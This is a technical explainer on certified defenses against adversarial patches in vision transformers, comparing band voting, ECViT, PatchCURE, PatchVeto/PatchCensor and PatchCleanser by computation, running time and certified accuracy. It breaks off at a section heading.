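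They also tested ViT-Base with 75-pixel blocks at every stride from 1 to 20. A stride of 18 certified about as many images as the full set. It leaves 13 × 13 = 169 blocks, which is about 300 times fewer, not the 18-fold saving they describe. If ViT-Base speeds up as much from dropping tokens as ViT-Small, voting over these blocks would take about 33 seconds. Voting over all 224 bands takes about as long and certifies more images.

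Rounding makes 18 a favorable stride. A 32-pixel patch touches the blocks that start within 106 neighboring positions in each direction, and 106/18 = 5.9, which rounds up only slightly to 6. The patch can then touch 36 of the 169 blocks, or 21%, compared with 25% at a stride of 14. However, 18 does not divide 224 either. If the blocks wrap around from a last start at 216, the patch can touch seven starting positions in each direction, or 49 blocks (29%). The good result at this stride may therefore come from an undercount at the edges.

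## Confining self-attention to isolated bands

Dropping blank tokens reduces the computation in each run, but the transformer still runs once per band. ECViT, the system of Chen and colleagues, processes several bands in a single run. It replaces the transformer's global self-attention with isolated band attention, in which a token receives information only from tokens in its own band.

### Several bands in one pass

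For an image w pixels wide and bands b pixels wide, the procedure is as follows.

1. Lay ⌈w/b⌉ windows side by side across the image, each of them full height and b pixels wide. Every window is one band.
2. Run the transformer on all the windows together, but compute self-attention separately inside each one. Record one vote per window.
3. Shift all the windows one pixel to the right and repeat, for b passes in total.

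With 19-pixel bands on a 224-pixel image, the first pass has 12 windows, which start at columns 0, 19, 38 and so on up to 209. After 19 passes, a window has started at each of the 224 columns, so the defender gets the same votes as 224 separate runs would give.

The windows rarely fit the image exactly. Twelve 19-pixel windows span 228 pixels, so the last one wraps around the edge, and four of the 228 votes from 19 passes repeat earlier ones. With 37-pixel bands, seven windows span 259 pixels, and 35 of the 259 votes are repeats. The defender must count each band only once, or a 32-pixel patch near the left edge could control up to 103 of 259 votes instead of the 68 of 224 assumed in the proof.

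### Why this is the same work as dropping tokens

By the formula from the previous section, a band has about hb/p² tokens and a full image hw/p². Token dropping runs w bands separately, and isolated band attention makes b passes over a full image's worth of tokens. The two totals are equal:

$$w\cdot\frac{hb}{p^2}\;=\;b\cdot\frac{hw}{p^2}.$$

For 19-pixel bands, both come to 3,724 tokens. The fully connected layers process each token separately, so they require the same amount of computation in both cases.

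The attention step costs the same too. With d entries per token, attention inside one window takes on the order of (hb/p²)²d operations. One pass has w/b windows and there are b passes, which gives

$$b\cdot\frac{w}{b}\cdot\left(\frac{hb}{p^2}\right)^2 d\;=\;w\left(\frac{hb}{p^2}\right)^2 d.$$

The right-hand side is the amount of arithmetic attention needs in w separate runs with the blank tokens dropped. So isolated band attention saves no arithmetic over token dropping. Both need much less than the baseline Chen and colleagues use, which runs the full network on every band, blank tokens included.

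Combining 12 bands in one pass changes how the work reaches the graphics processor, which is fastest when it can process many tokens at once. A single 19-pixel band has only 28 or 42 tokens. But a defender who drops tokens can get the same effect by stacking bands from one or more images into a batch. With 1,024 images in a batch, as in the published timings, there is plenty of parallel work even if each image's bands run one at a time.

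*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a faster defense, lists 920.8 billion operations per image for both ECViT and the token-dropping defense of Salman and colleagues when the bands are 37 pixels wide. An undefended ViT-Base needs 17.6 billion. A 37-pixel band touches 3.25 of the 14 token columns on average, so 224 bands should take roughly 224 × 17.6 × 3.25/14 ≈ 915 billion operations, very close to the listed figure. Xiang and colleagues had to write ECViT's inference code themselves, so their count describes the published method and may not match the original program.

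Chen and colleagues also expected better accuracy, because they believed the redundant information in blank tokens harms the classifier. Their experiments don't separate this effect from that of the reconstruction task. Isolated band attention probably has little effect on accuracy by itself, because Salman and colleagues found that dropping the blank tokens barely changed accuracy, and the two methods do the same computation on each band.

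### What the bands must not share

The proof holds only if an m-pixel patch changes at most Δ = m + b − 1 votes. With token dropping, this limit is easy to enforce because most runs receive no patch pixels. In ECViT, the windows of each pass cover the whole image, so every pass contains the patch, and the certificate depends on the code keeping the windows completely separate.

Attention weights between windows must be exactly zero. Even a small leak could break the certificate because, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues note, a patch can absorb attention across layers. To ensure this, an implementation can treat each window as a separate sequence, or set the scores between windows to minus infinity before normalizing them. Subtracting a large fixed number, such as 100, from these scores is not enough for a proof, because the resulting weights are still positive and an attacker who can raise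 the scores can offset the subtraction.

Each window also needs its own class token. If all 12 windows shared one, that token would take in information from the patch in every pass, and the attacker could influence all the votes.

Normalization is safe if it works on one token at a time, as layer normalization in a standard vision transformer does. Any quantity computed over the whole pass, such as a shared scale factor for low-precision arithmetic that depends on the largest value across all windows, would connect the windows.

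The least obvious leak is at the edges of the bands. Token squares are 16 pixels wide, so a 19-pixel band that starts at column 0 ends at column 18, three pixels into the second token column. The next band starts in the same token column, at column 19. If the network makes one token from the whole square and uses it in both bands, the first band's vote depends on pixels up to column 31.

This increases the patch reach. A 32-pixel patch can touch three token columns, which together are 48 pixels wide. Without blanking at the band edges, it affects every band that shares one of these token columns, so

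$$\Delta=48+19-1=66,$$

compared with 50 for properly separated bands. The winner would need a lead of more than 132 votes, not 100. With 37-pixel bands, the requirement would rise from 136 to 168. A program that used the smaller numbers could issue false certificates.

To avoid this, the network has to compute the straddling token separately for each band, after blanking the pixels outside that band. Alternatively, it can start a new token grid at each band's left edge, as long as it blanks the part of the last token column that extends past the band's right edge.

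Chen and colleagues don't explain how they treat bands that don't line up with the grid, and their token count of hb/p² ignores the grid. ECViT's certified accuracies are valid only if its implementation blanks those pixels or uses the larger Δ. The paper links to no code, and Xiang and colleagues list ECViT among the defenses without public code or model weights.

Separate copies also make each pass larger than the formula gives. Counting every token square that a band touches, the 224 bands of 19 pixels contain 6,664 tokens in total, almost 80% more than the 3,724 above. For 37-pixel bands, the excess is about 40%. Token dropping has the same overhead, so the two methods remain equivalent.

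### Running times

Chen and colleagues measured how long a complete vote takes for 1,024 images. Their plain ViT-Base processes the blank tokens, so its time is the same for every band width. The last two rows of the table compare the measured speed-up with two predictions. The first is the ratio w/b, and the second is the 14 token columns of a full image divided by the average number of columns that a band touches.

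| | b = 19 | b = 25 | b = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT-Base, seconds | 136.75 | 136.75 | 136.75 |
| ECViT-B, seconds | 16.63 | 22.72 | 40.50 |
| Measured speed-up | 8.2 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Width ratio w/b | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Ratio of token columns | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

The speed-up is 56% to 70% of the width ratio. Partly covered token squares account for some of the shortfall. The times also include image preparation, some of which takes as long for ECViT as for the plain network.

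The token counts don't fully explain the running times either. At 19 pixels, ECViT is faster than the count predicts. Its larger passes may use the processor more efficiently, or it may save time by not preparing 224 masked copies of each image. It could also be processing fewer tokens than the bands touch. At 37 pixels, it is slower than predicted. Between these two widths, the running time grows by a factor of 2.4, while the number of tokens grows by a factor of only 1.5. Repeated windows would add about 14% at the larger width, which isn't enough to explain the difference.

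The smaller model shows the same pattern, so random timing variation is an unlikely cause. The plain ViT-Small takes 87.13 seconds, while the small ECViT takes 9.66, 13.20 and 23.54 seconds at the three widths, for speed-ups of 9.0, 6.6 and 3.7. The time again grows by a factor of 2.4 from the narrowest to the widest band.

The reported times for ECViT-B and the token-dropping ViT-Base of Salman and colleagues aren't directly comparable. ECViT-B appears almost twice as fast as the ViT-Base, which takes 31.5 seconds with 19-pixel bands. However, Salman and colleagues measured that time on an A100 and left out image loading, whereas Chen and colleagues included preprocessing and don't name the processor they used for timing, although they trained on V100s, which are older.

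No single factor converts times from one set-up to the other. For networks without token dropping, Chen and colleagues' set-up was between 1.0 and 2.2 times as fast as Salman and colleagues', depending on the network. A complete vote with ResNet-50 took Salman and colleagues 149.5 seconds and Chen and colleagues 69.0. For ViT-Base, 224 full runs would take about 213 seconds in the first set-up and took 136.75 in the second. For ViT-Small, the times are about 90 and 87 seconds.

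Comparing each defense with its own baseline is more informative. With 19-pixel bands, dropping tokens made Salman and colleagues' ViT-Base 6.8 times as fast, and isolated band attention made Chen and colleagues' 8.2 times as fast. With 37-pixel bands, the factors are 3.6 and 3.4. These speedups are similar enough to be consistent with the two methods doing the same arithmetic.

Xiang and colleagues timed both defenses on an RTX A4000 graphics processor, with four images per batch and 37-pixel bands. ECViT processed 2.25 images per second and the token-dropping defense 0.8. But for single images, the two took almost equally long, 1.59 and 1.58 seconds. If ECViT were faster because it combines bands in one pass, it should have been faster on single images too, so the difference may come from how Xiang and colleagues wrote the code.

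Their results do show how much speed depends on the implementation. An undefended ViT-Base processed 191.7 images per second in the same test. The token-dropping defense needs about 52 times as many operations but was 240 times slower, whereas Salman and colleagues measured a 62-fold slowdown for the same band width. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low memory use of these defenses to a special implementation. The program may run the bands one after another, which would explain the low memory use but leave much of the processor idle.

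### Confining attention only in the early layers

Isolated band attention keeps the bands separate through all 12 layers of ViT-Base, so the model predicts a class for each band from that band's pixels alone. PatchCURE, by Xiang and colleagues, confines attention in the first layers and lets information from different parts of the image mix in the later ones.

The idea builds on *PatchGuard* (2020), which used convolutional networks with small receptive fields. The receptive field of a value inside a network is the part of the image that can affect it. If this part is small, a patch can corrupt only a few values, and the final step can be designed to limit their effect. PatchGuard used BagNet, a ResNet-50 modified by reducing many filters to a single pixel. With a receptive field of 17 × 17 pixels, BagNet has about the same top-five accuracy on ImageNet as AlexNet, an early deep network that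 can combine information from the whole image.

PatchCURE classifies an image in three steps.

1. Run the first k layers once, with attention confined to small groups of tokens.
2. Hide different groups of the resulting tokens and run the remaining 12 − k layers on each partly hidden version.
3. Compare the labels from these versions to recover the right one. The comparison uses the two-round masking procedure from *PatchCleanser*.

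Xiang and colleagues tested three group shapes. A 14 × 1 group is one full-height token column, 16 pixels wide, and a 14 × 2 group is two columns. A 2 × 2 group covers a 32 × 32 pixel square. Unlike ECViT's windows, the groups always line up with the token grid and never overlap. One pass covers the whole image without any shifting.

To certify an image, PatchCURE first calculates how many groups the patch can corrupt. It uses the same formula as for bands with a stride, but replaces the band width with the width of the receptive field and the stride with the distance between neighboring groups. A 32-pixel patch can corrupt three of the 14 single columns, or two of the seven double columns. With 2 × 2 groups, it can corrupt two in each direction, for a total of four out of 49. The masking procedure then has to withstand arbitrary changes to these groups.

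Confining attention lowers accuracy somewhat even without an attacker. The next table shows this for undefended networks that use each kind of attention in all 12 layers and combine all the tokens at the end.

| Attention | Clean accuracy | Images per second | Operations, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (ordinary ViT-Base) | 83.7% | 191.7 | 17.6 |
| Groups of 14 × 2 tokens | 79.4% | 195.2 | 17.6 |
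| Groups of 14 × 1 tokens | 77.4% | 190.4 | 18.1 |
| Groups of 2 × 2 tokens | 72.7% | 166.7 | 21.1 |

Clean accuracy falls by 4 to 11 points, with the largest drop for the smallest groups. These results come closer to isolating the effect of confined attention than any of the ECViT experiments. But they don't apply directly to band voting, because these networks still combine evidence from all groups before predicting a class.

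The running times hardly improve, because attention accounts for only a few percent of the computation in ViT-Base. The smallest groups are slower than global attention because each group needs its own class token, so 49 groups raise the number of tokens from 197 to 245, and the program also has to rearrange the tokens in memory. This supports the explanation that ECViT's speed-up comes from skipping blank tokens rather than from reducing the computation in attention.

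### Choosing where to split the network

The number of confined layers, k, sets the balance between speed and accuracy. Xiang and colleagues report these results on ImageNet for 32-pixel patches.

| Groups | Confined layers k | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 2 | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 14 × 2 | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 14 × 2 | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
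| 14 × 2 | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 14 × 2 | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| 14 × 1 | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| 14 × 1 | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| 2 × 2 | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

At k = 12, every transformer layer runs only once. The masking procedure repeats only an average over the visible tokens and one linear layer, which takes almost no time, so the defended network is nearly as fast as an undefended ViT-Base. At k = 11, the last transformer layer must run on every masked version, which alone reduces the speed by 43%.

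With 14 × 2 groups, most of the possible gain in accuracy comes from the last six layers. Moving the split from layer 12 to layer 6 adds 3.5 points of clean accuracy and 3.3 points of certified accuracy. Moving it further, to k = 0, adds less than half a point to each and reduces speed by another 43%.

The shape of the groups has a much larger effect when k is small. At k = 0 no layer is confined, so the shape only determines which tokens the masking procedure hides. Small square regions fit a square patch closely and leave most of the image visible, which explains the 61.6% certified accuracy. But there are many more of them to try, so the defense processes only two images per second. At k = 12, certified accuracy is between 44% and 47% for all three shapes, because the smaller groups make the network itself less accurate.

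A defender can also use extra computing time to run a bigger network. ViT-Large with 14 × 2 groups in all its 24 layers reaches 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second. ViT-Base with nine confined layers is about as fast and comes within a percentage point or two on both accuracies, but uses less than half the memory.

### How PatchCURE compares with band voting

With self-attention confined to 14 × 2 groups in all 12 layers, PatchCURE has almost the same clean accuracy as ECViT, 78.3% compared with 78.6%. It certifies 44.2% of ImageNet images, 2.5 points more than ECViT. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it was also 84 times as fast, mainly because it makes one pass over the image rather than 37.

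The accuracy comparison is not fully controlled. Xiang and colleagues took ECViT's accuracies from the original paper and started their own networks from MAE weights. MAE pretraining teaches a network to reconstruct images from a small share of their token squares, which prepares it well for hidden regions. They also hid random tokens at the split layer during training on ImageNet.

Xiang and colleagues tested the effect of the final step more directly by giving the same confined transformers to PatchGuard, which combines the groups with a simpler rule. Certified accuracy dropped from 44.2% to 23.1% with 14 × 2 groups, from 47.1% to 29.9% with 14 × 1 groups, and from 46.8% to 33.0% with 2 × 2 groups. Confining attention limits how many tokens a patch can corrupt, but much of the certified accuracy comes from the masking procedure. Xiang and colleagues didn't test the same networks with a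 plain vote.

Transformers also did better than convolutional networks in this design, but mainly in clean accuracy. PatchCURE with BagNet reached 65% to 72% clean accuracy, depending on the receptive field, and at best 44.1% certified accuracy. The fully confined transformers reached 71% to 78% clean accuracy and at best 47.1% certified accuracy. As in the earlier comparisons, the two types of network also differed in training, since the BagNets were trained from scratch.

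On CIFAR-10, the fast version of PatchCURE certifies 67.6% of images at 190 images per second, compared with 76.4% at 2.3 images per second for ECViT. With 2 × 2 groups and three confined layers, PatchCURE certifies 80.5% but processes only 5 images per second. Its test is slightly harder because it uses 32-pixel patches on images enlarged to 224 pixels, while the 4 × 4 patches in the ECViT experiments correspond to 28 pixels at that size.

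Larger patches hurt the 14 × 2 version most, since each group it loses is 32 pixels wide. Column-shaped groups, like vertical bands, are also weak against wide patches. A strip one pixel tall that spans the image overlaps every column group but only seven of the 49 square groups, so PatchCURE can't certify any image against it with column groups. Xiang and colleagues tested a version with square 2 × 2 groups and k = 12 against two separate 32-pixel patches, and it certified 34.9% of ImageNet images. Bands 19 pixels wide can withstand two such patches only with a nearly unanimous vote.

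Unlike a band vote, PatchCURE's masking procedure needs an estimate of the patch's size and shape before it classifies an image, because its masks must be large enough to cover every token the patch can corrupt.

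## Consensus over attention masks: detecting a patch

Band voting and PatchCURE aim to return the right label even when a patch is present. If raising an alarm is acceptable instead, a simpler method is enough. The defender hides a small window of the image, moves the window through every position, and raises an alarm if the classifier's label ever changes. Most of the image stays visible in every run, so an ordinary pretrained vision transformer can classify the masked images without retraining.

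Huang and Li (2021), in *Zero-Shot Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches with Vision Transformers*, built this idea into a defense called PatchVeto. They later extended it with Lei Ma as PatchCensor (2023), which keeps the same rule and adds experiments. (A search found no paper named PatchVote, and descriptions of a defense by that name fit PatchVeto.)

The closest predecessor is Minority Reports, a 2020 defense that slides a blank square over the image and compares a convolutional network's predictions across positions. It needs special training and tries too many positions to be practical on ImageNet-size images.

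Huang and Li give two reasons for settling for detection. A patch can cover the only part of the image that identifies the object, and then no method can recover the label. The recovery methods they compared also lose accuracy on ordinary images. They suggest that a driving assistant could hand control to the driver when its prediction can't be trusted.

### One run for each mask

PatchVeto classifies an image as follows.

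1. Run the pretrained transformer on the whole image and record its label.
2. Choose a window of neighboring tokens, run the transformer again without letting any other token attend to those in the window, and record the label.
3. Repeat step 2 for every position of the window in the token grid.
4. If all the labels agree, return that label. Otherwise, raise an alarm.

Each vote comes from a complete run of the transformer, not from a single token. One differing label is enough to reject the prediction, hence the name PatchVeto.

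The rule in step 2 is called an attention mask. If M is the set of tokens in the window, the attention weights become

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(Z_{ij})}{\sum_{q\notin M}\exp(Z_{iq})}\ \text{ for } j\notin M,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=0\ \text{ for } j\in M.$$

The mask has to apply in all 12 layers. A token in the window keeps its content from layer to layer, so if even one later layer let other tokens attend to it, the patch could still influence the class token. With the mask in every layer, the class token is the same as it would be without the window's tokens.

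### Why a single untouched run is enough

Let f(x) be the transformer's label for the whole image x, and let $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$ be its labels under the K masks. Suppose the clean image passes the test with label c:

$$f(x)=f_1(x)=\dots=f_K(x)=c.$$

An attacker now adds a patch, which gives the image x′. The windows are large enough that at least one of them, say window j, contains every token the patch touches. Outside that window the two images are identical, so run j gives the same label for both, $f_j(x')=f_j(x)=c$. If x′ passes the test, all its labels agree, and therefore

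$$f(x')=f_j(x')=c.$$

The system therefore either returns c or raises an alarm. If c is the correct label, the image is certified for detection.

The proof requires every masked run to classify the clean image correctly. A 32-pixel patch that straddles the token grid touches a 3 × 3 block of tokens, and only one window of that size covers the block. Each window is the only protection against some patch positions, so one wrong label among the masked runs leaves those positions unprotected. The proof doesn't require a lead over the other classes, because the run that masks the whole patch still gives the correct label. Even if the attacker controls every other run, including the one on the whole image, the runs can't all agree on a wrong label.

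### Counting the masks

If token squares are p pixels wide, a patch m pixels wide touches at most

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{m}{p}\right\rceil+1$$

token columns, and the same number of rows. For a 32-pixel patch and 16-pixel squares, N is 3. A 3 × 3 window fits into the 14 × 14 grid at 12 positions across and 12 down, so PatchVeto needs 144 masked runs, each with 187 of the 196 tokens.

This formula sometimes gives a value that is one too high. For a 33-pixel patch it gives N = 4, although the patch can never touch more than three columns. A window of n × n tokens protects against every square patch up to (n − 1)p + 1 pixels wide, so the same 144 runs cover all sizes up to 33 pixels. Certified accuracy therefore falls in steps as patches grow. When CIFAR-10 images are enlarged to 224 pixels, a 5 × 5 patch becomes 35 × 35 pixels, which is just over the 33-pixel limit and needs 4 × 4 windows.

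Masking takes more computation than voting over bands, even though it uses fewer runs. Its 144 runs process 144 × 187 = 26,928 tokens. The 224 runs on 19-pixel bands, most with 28 tokens each, process about a quarter as many.

Based on Salman and colleagues' timings, PatchVeto with ViT-Base would take about 131 seconds to process 1,024 images if it dropped the hidden tokens, about four times as long as their full band vote.

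Huang and Li timed single images on an older V100 processor. An ordinary prediction took about 12 milliseconds. Checking it took about 240 milliseconds with the 169 masks used for 16-pixel patches, and 126 milliseconds with the 49 masks used for 112-pixel patches. The check with 169 masks took only 20 times as long as one prediction, probably because a single image leaves much of the processor idle, so a busy server couldn't count on the same ratio.

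### Fewer, larger masks

A transformer with larger token squares needs fewer masks. With 32-pixel squares, a 224-pixel image has 49 tokens, and a 32-pixel patch touches at most a 2 × 2 block of them. The defense then needs 36 masks, with one run per mask and 45 tokens per run. That is 1,620 tokens in total, about a seventeenth of the usual number.

Huang and Li compared versions of ViT-Base with 16-pixel and 32-pixel squares on 1,000 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy was similar, and the check was much faster with the larger squares. But with the larger squares, the windows fit some patches poorly. A 47-pixel patch needs a window 96 pixels wide instead of 64.

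Among the versions of the network with 16-pixel squares, the small one was faster and had higher certified accuracy than the base and large ones. Huang and Li suspect that it overfits less and so copes better with missing tokens. The sample of 1,000 images is too small to establish a small difference in accuracy, but the small version is clearly faster.

Huang and Li use every window position, but a defender can also keep the network and move the window by more than one token at a time. A 4 × 4 window moved in steps of two still covers every 3 × 3 block, and it has 36 positions, compared with 144 for a 3 × 3 window moved one token at a time. These 36 windows are among the 121 that PatchVeto uses against 48-pixel patches, so any image that passes with all 121 also passes with the 36. The accuracy already measured with 121 windows is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy with 36. The table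 applies the same reasoning to larger steps, using Huang and Li's results for the pretrained ViT-Base on ImageNet.

| Window, in tokens | Step | Masked runs | Tokens per run | Certified accuracy, 32-pixel patch | Alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 144 | 187 | 67.2% | 26.5% |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 36 | 180 | at least 61.9% | at most 33.0% |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 16 | 171 | at least 56.4% | at most 39.6% |
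| 6 × 6 | 4 | 9 | 160 | at least 50.5% | at most 46.3% |

A step of two cuts the check's computation to about a quarter, roughly the same as a full band vote, and lowers certified accuracy by at most 5.3 points.

### False alarms

With 32-pixel patches, PatchVeto has 81.8% clean accuracy and 67.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet. The clean accuracy ignores alarms, so it is the accuracy of the pretrained transformer, which PatchVeto leaves unchanged.

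| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All runs agree | 672 | 63 |
| Alarm | 146 | 119 |

The system raises an alarm on 265 of these images although none contains a patch. The transformer had the right answer for 146 of those 265. An operator who sends every alarm to a person gets only 672 correct answers automatically, so in practice the accuracy on ordinary images is 67.2%. Some earlier work on detection counted alarms as errors in clean accuracy, and Huang and Li point out that they define it differently.

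The 119 alarms on wrong labels are useful because they catch errors not caused by an attack. When all runs agree, the label is right 91.4% of the time, compared with 81.8% without the test.

Larger patches need larger windows, which make agreement less likely. Huang and Li tested the pretrained ViT-Base as it was and after fine-tuning it on images with randomly hidden squares, separately for each patch size.

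| Patch side | Masks | Certified, pretrained | Alarms, pretrained | Certified, fine-tuned | Alarms, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 169 | 72.0% | 19.7% | 73.7% | 18.1% |
| 32 pixels | 144 | 67.2% | 26.5% | 69.4% | 24.1% |
| 48 pixels | 121 | 61.9% | 33.0% | 65.0% | 29.7% |
| 64 pixels | 100 | 56.4% | 39.6% | 60.5% | 35.1% |
| 80 pixels | 81 | 50.5% | 46.3% | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| 96 pixels | 64 | 44.1% | 53.3% | 50.7% | 46.2% |
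| 112 pixels | 49 | 37.1% | 60.9% | 45.6% | 51.8% |

At a patch size of 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, the pretrained system still certifies more than a third of the images, but it also raises an alarm on three out of five ordinary photographs. Certified recovery by voting over 19-pixel bands is impossible for patches larger than 93 pixels.

Fine-tuning adds 2.2 points of certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches and 8.5 against the largest ones. The main comparison in the 2023 paper lists PatchCensor with 81.8% clean and 69.4% certified accuracy, but these figures come from different networks. The fine-tuned network with 69.4% certified accuracy had 82.7% clean accuracy.

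Skipping this fine-tuning works less well for traffic signs. On a German traffic sign dataset, certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image was 40.9% without fine-tuning and 70.3% with it. Huang and Li report 83.7% for the same patch size in their main comparison and don't explain the difference. They recommend fine-tuning when the object fills most of the picture, as these signs do, because a window usually hides part of it.

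Small objects are less of a problem for masks than for bands. Huang and Li shrank CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 20 pixels and certified them against patches covering 2.4% of the frame. PatchCensor's certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%, while that of a vote over bands with a convolutional network fell from 51.9% to 1.0%. Most bands miss a small object, but a small mask leaves it at least partly visible in most runs. PatchCensor certifies detection and the band vote certifies recovery, so comparing the drops is more useful than comparing the accuracies themselves.

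### How much the transformer contributes

Like the proof for bands, the consensus proof doesn't depend on the type of network. To see what the transformer adds, Huang and Li built an improved version of Minority Reports that uses PatchVeto's window positions with a pretrained ResNet50. The two networks were almost equally accurate on whole images, at 81.8% and 80.6%.

Without fine-tuning, the ResNet certified 56.0% of ImageNet images against 32-pixel patches, 11 points less than the transformer. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 2% of the image, the ResNet certified 68.5% and the transformer 90.1%. These results fit the earlier evidence that transformers handle missing tokens well even if they have never trained on partly hidden images.

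Training narrows the gap. On CIFAR-10, five epochs of fine-tuning raised the ResNet to 86.8% and the transformer to 92.8%. Against patches covering a quarter of the image, the fine-tuned ResNet reached 65.6% certified accuracy, compared with 55.9% for the transformer.

On ImageNet, five epochs of training barely changed the ResNet's certified accuracy and lowered its clean accuracy to 75.5%. After 24 epochs, certified accuracy was 61.1% and clean accuracy was 78.1%, and both had been rising with longer training. So the transformer's lead over a well-trained ResNet is probably smaller than 11 points, though Huang and Li's longest run still trailed the untrained PatchVeto by 6 points.

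### Other shapes and several patches

Windows don't have to be square. A defender could hide one row of tokens at a time, in 14 runs, to detect a horizontal strip one pixel tall and as wide as the image, which defeats vertical bands completely. A defender who doesn't know the shape in advance can combine several sets of windows and require agreement across all of them, but this takes more runs and causes more false alarms. Huang and Li tested only squares, and the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) notes that other shapes could reduce accuracy.

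Two separate patches are harder to detect because one run must hide both. With 144 windows, there are 144 × 143/2 = 10,296 pairs to try. Huang and Li expected this growth and left the problem open. The sixteen 5 × 5 windows from the table above would need only 120 pairs, but each run would hide up to a quarter of the image. *ViP*, a later transformer defense, certifies detection of two patches.

### Images without a certificate

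A clean image on which the runs disagree has no certificate. The disagreement triggers the alarm even without a patch, and an attacker may be able to add a patch that turns the alarm off.

Huang and Li found a real case on ImageNet. The photograph shows a mud turtle. On the clean image, 69 runs answered "mud turtle" and 53 answered "terrapin", so the system raised an alarm. After they added a patch, all 122 runs answered "terrapin", and the system accepted the wrong label. (The total matches the 121 masks for a 48-pixel patch plus the ordinary run.)

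This doesn't contradict the proof, because the clean image had failed the test. The attack worked because the run that hid the patch already produced the label "terrapin", so the attacker only had to make the other runs produce it too. A wrong label can go undetected only if the clean image already gets that label under a mask that hides the patch. Confusing two kinds of turtle is a mild error, as Huang and Li note, but the same can happen with labels that matter more. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, give the example of a cliff warning that the classifier mistakes for a sign lifting the speed limit. The clean sign triggers an alarm, but a patch could prevent it.

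If all of PatchVeto's runs agree on a received image, the clean original might still have triggered an alarm, and the operator can't check because they never see the original. Agreement therefore proves less than a recovery proof, which guarantees that the clean original has the same label.

Huang and Li therefore call their guarantee statistical. If future images resemble the test images, about 67.2% of them will be safe from an unnoticed wrong label, and at most 32.8% will not. They consider this adequate in practice and argue that the remaining errors come from the classifier's own imperfections, but an attacker can exploit those imperfections. When Zhou and colleagues attacked images that their detectors couldn't certify, the vast majority were misclassified without raising an alarm. This suggests that the failure rate under attack could be close to the 32.8% upper bound.

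Their own detector, HiCert, closes much of this gap by also raising an alarm when any masked run has low confidence. It can certify a clean image even if some masked runs give wrong labels, as long as each wrong label has confidence below a threshold. If a patch then makes the classifier return a wrong label, the masked run that hides the patch still gives the same output as before the attack. That run triggers the alarm either because its label is correct and disagrees with the new prediction, or because its label is wrong and has low confidence.

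For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, Zhou and colleagues report that HiCert has a gap of 0.1 points between clean and certified accuracy, compared with 9.1 for ViP. But HiCert raises more alarms on ordinary images, a tradeoff they accept for safety-critical uses. A detector that always raised an alarm would certify every image, so a certified detection figure means little without the false alarm rate.

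PatchGuard++, a 2021 detector that uses a convolutional network, instead ignores disagreement from runs with low confidence. This avoids some false alarms but certifies fewer images. In its published ImageNet results, changing the confidence threshold raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 39.0% and lowered clean accuracy, with alarms counted as errors, from 62.9% to 60.9%.

### Forcing an alarm

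Even on a certified image, an attacker can try to trigger the alarm. This is easier than changing the label of an undefended classifier, because changing the prediction in any one of the 145 runs is enough. If the windows are large enough to cover the patch, any patch that fools the transformer on a certified image triggers the alarm. Chattopadhyay and colleagues made a patch that fooled an undefended ViT-Base on almost every image.

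Whether a forced alarm matters depends on what happens after it. At a staffed checkpoint, it leads to an extra inspection. A driverless vehicle may have to stop, so an attacker could use a sticker to stop it.

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a stronger guarantee called unwavering certification. When an image has this certification, the system returns the right label under attack and raises no alarm. CrossCert provides the guarantee by running two recovery defenses and comparing their results. With a vision transformer, up to 44.68% of ImageNet images qualified, while CrossCert's accuracy for ordinary detection certificates was comparable to PatchCensor's.

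## Recovering the label while hiding only a small window

When PatchVeto raises an alarm on an attacked image, one of its runs hides the whole patch and so often gives the right label. That run is hard to identify because the attacker may control all the others. *PatchCleanser* finds it with a second round of masks.

### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser blanks square windows of pixels before the image reaches the network, so it works with any classifier. For every possible patch position, at least one mask must hide the whole patch. Masks M pixels wide that start s pixels apart do this for patches up to M − s + 1 pixels wide. The default set has 36 masks, with six positions across and six down. For a 32-pixel patch, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 in each direction. Each mask hides about 8% of the image.

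1. Run the classifier once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and go through the masks that gave a different one. Keep such a dissenting mask in place and add every mask in the set to it in turn. If all these two-mask runs give the dissenting label, return it.
3. If no dissenting mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

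Suppose a photograph of a dog contains an adversarial patch. Most masked runs give "cat", two give "fox", and one, whose mask hides the patch, gives "dog". Adding a second mask to the "dog" run only covers more of a clean picture, so the label stays "dog". In the "fox" runs, the patch stays visible until one of the second masks hides it and changes the label to "dog". The system therefore rejects "fox" and returns "dog".

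The certificate requires the classifier to be right under every pair of masks on the clean image x:

$$f(x\odot M_i\odot M_j)=y\quad\text{for all } i,j,$$

where ⊙ means applying a mask and y is the correct label. The case i = j covers the single masks.

To see why this is enough, let M* be a mask that hides the patch. Every run that includes M* gets the same input as on the clean image and returns y. If the system returns a label in step 1, all labels match the one under M*, so the result is y. If it returns a label in step 2, all two-mask runs agree, including the one that adds M*, so the result is again y. Step 3 could fail only if the most common label were wrong. But then M* would be a dissenting mask, all its two-mask runs would return y, and the system would already have returned a label in step 2.

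### The number of runs

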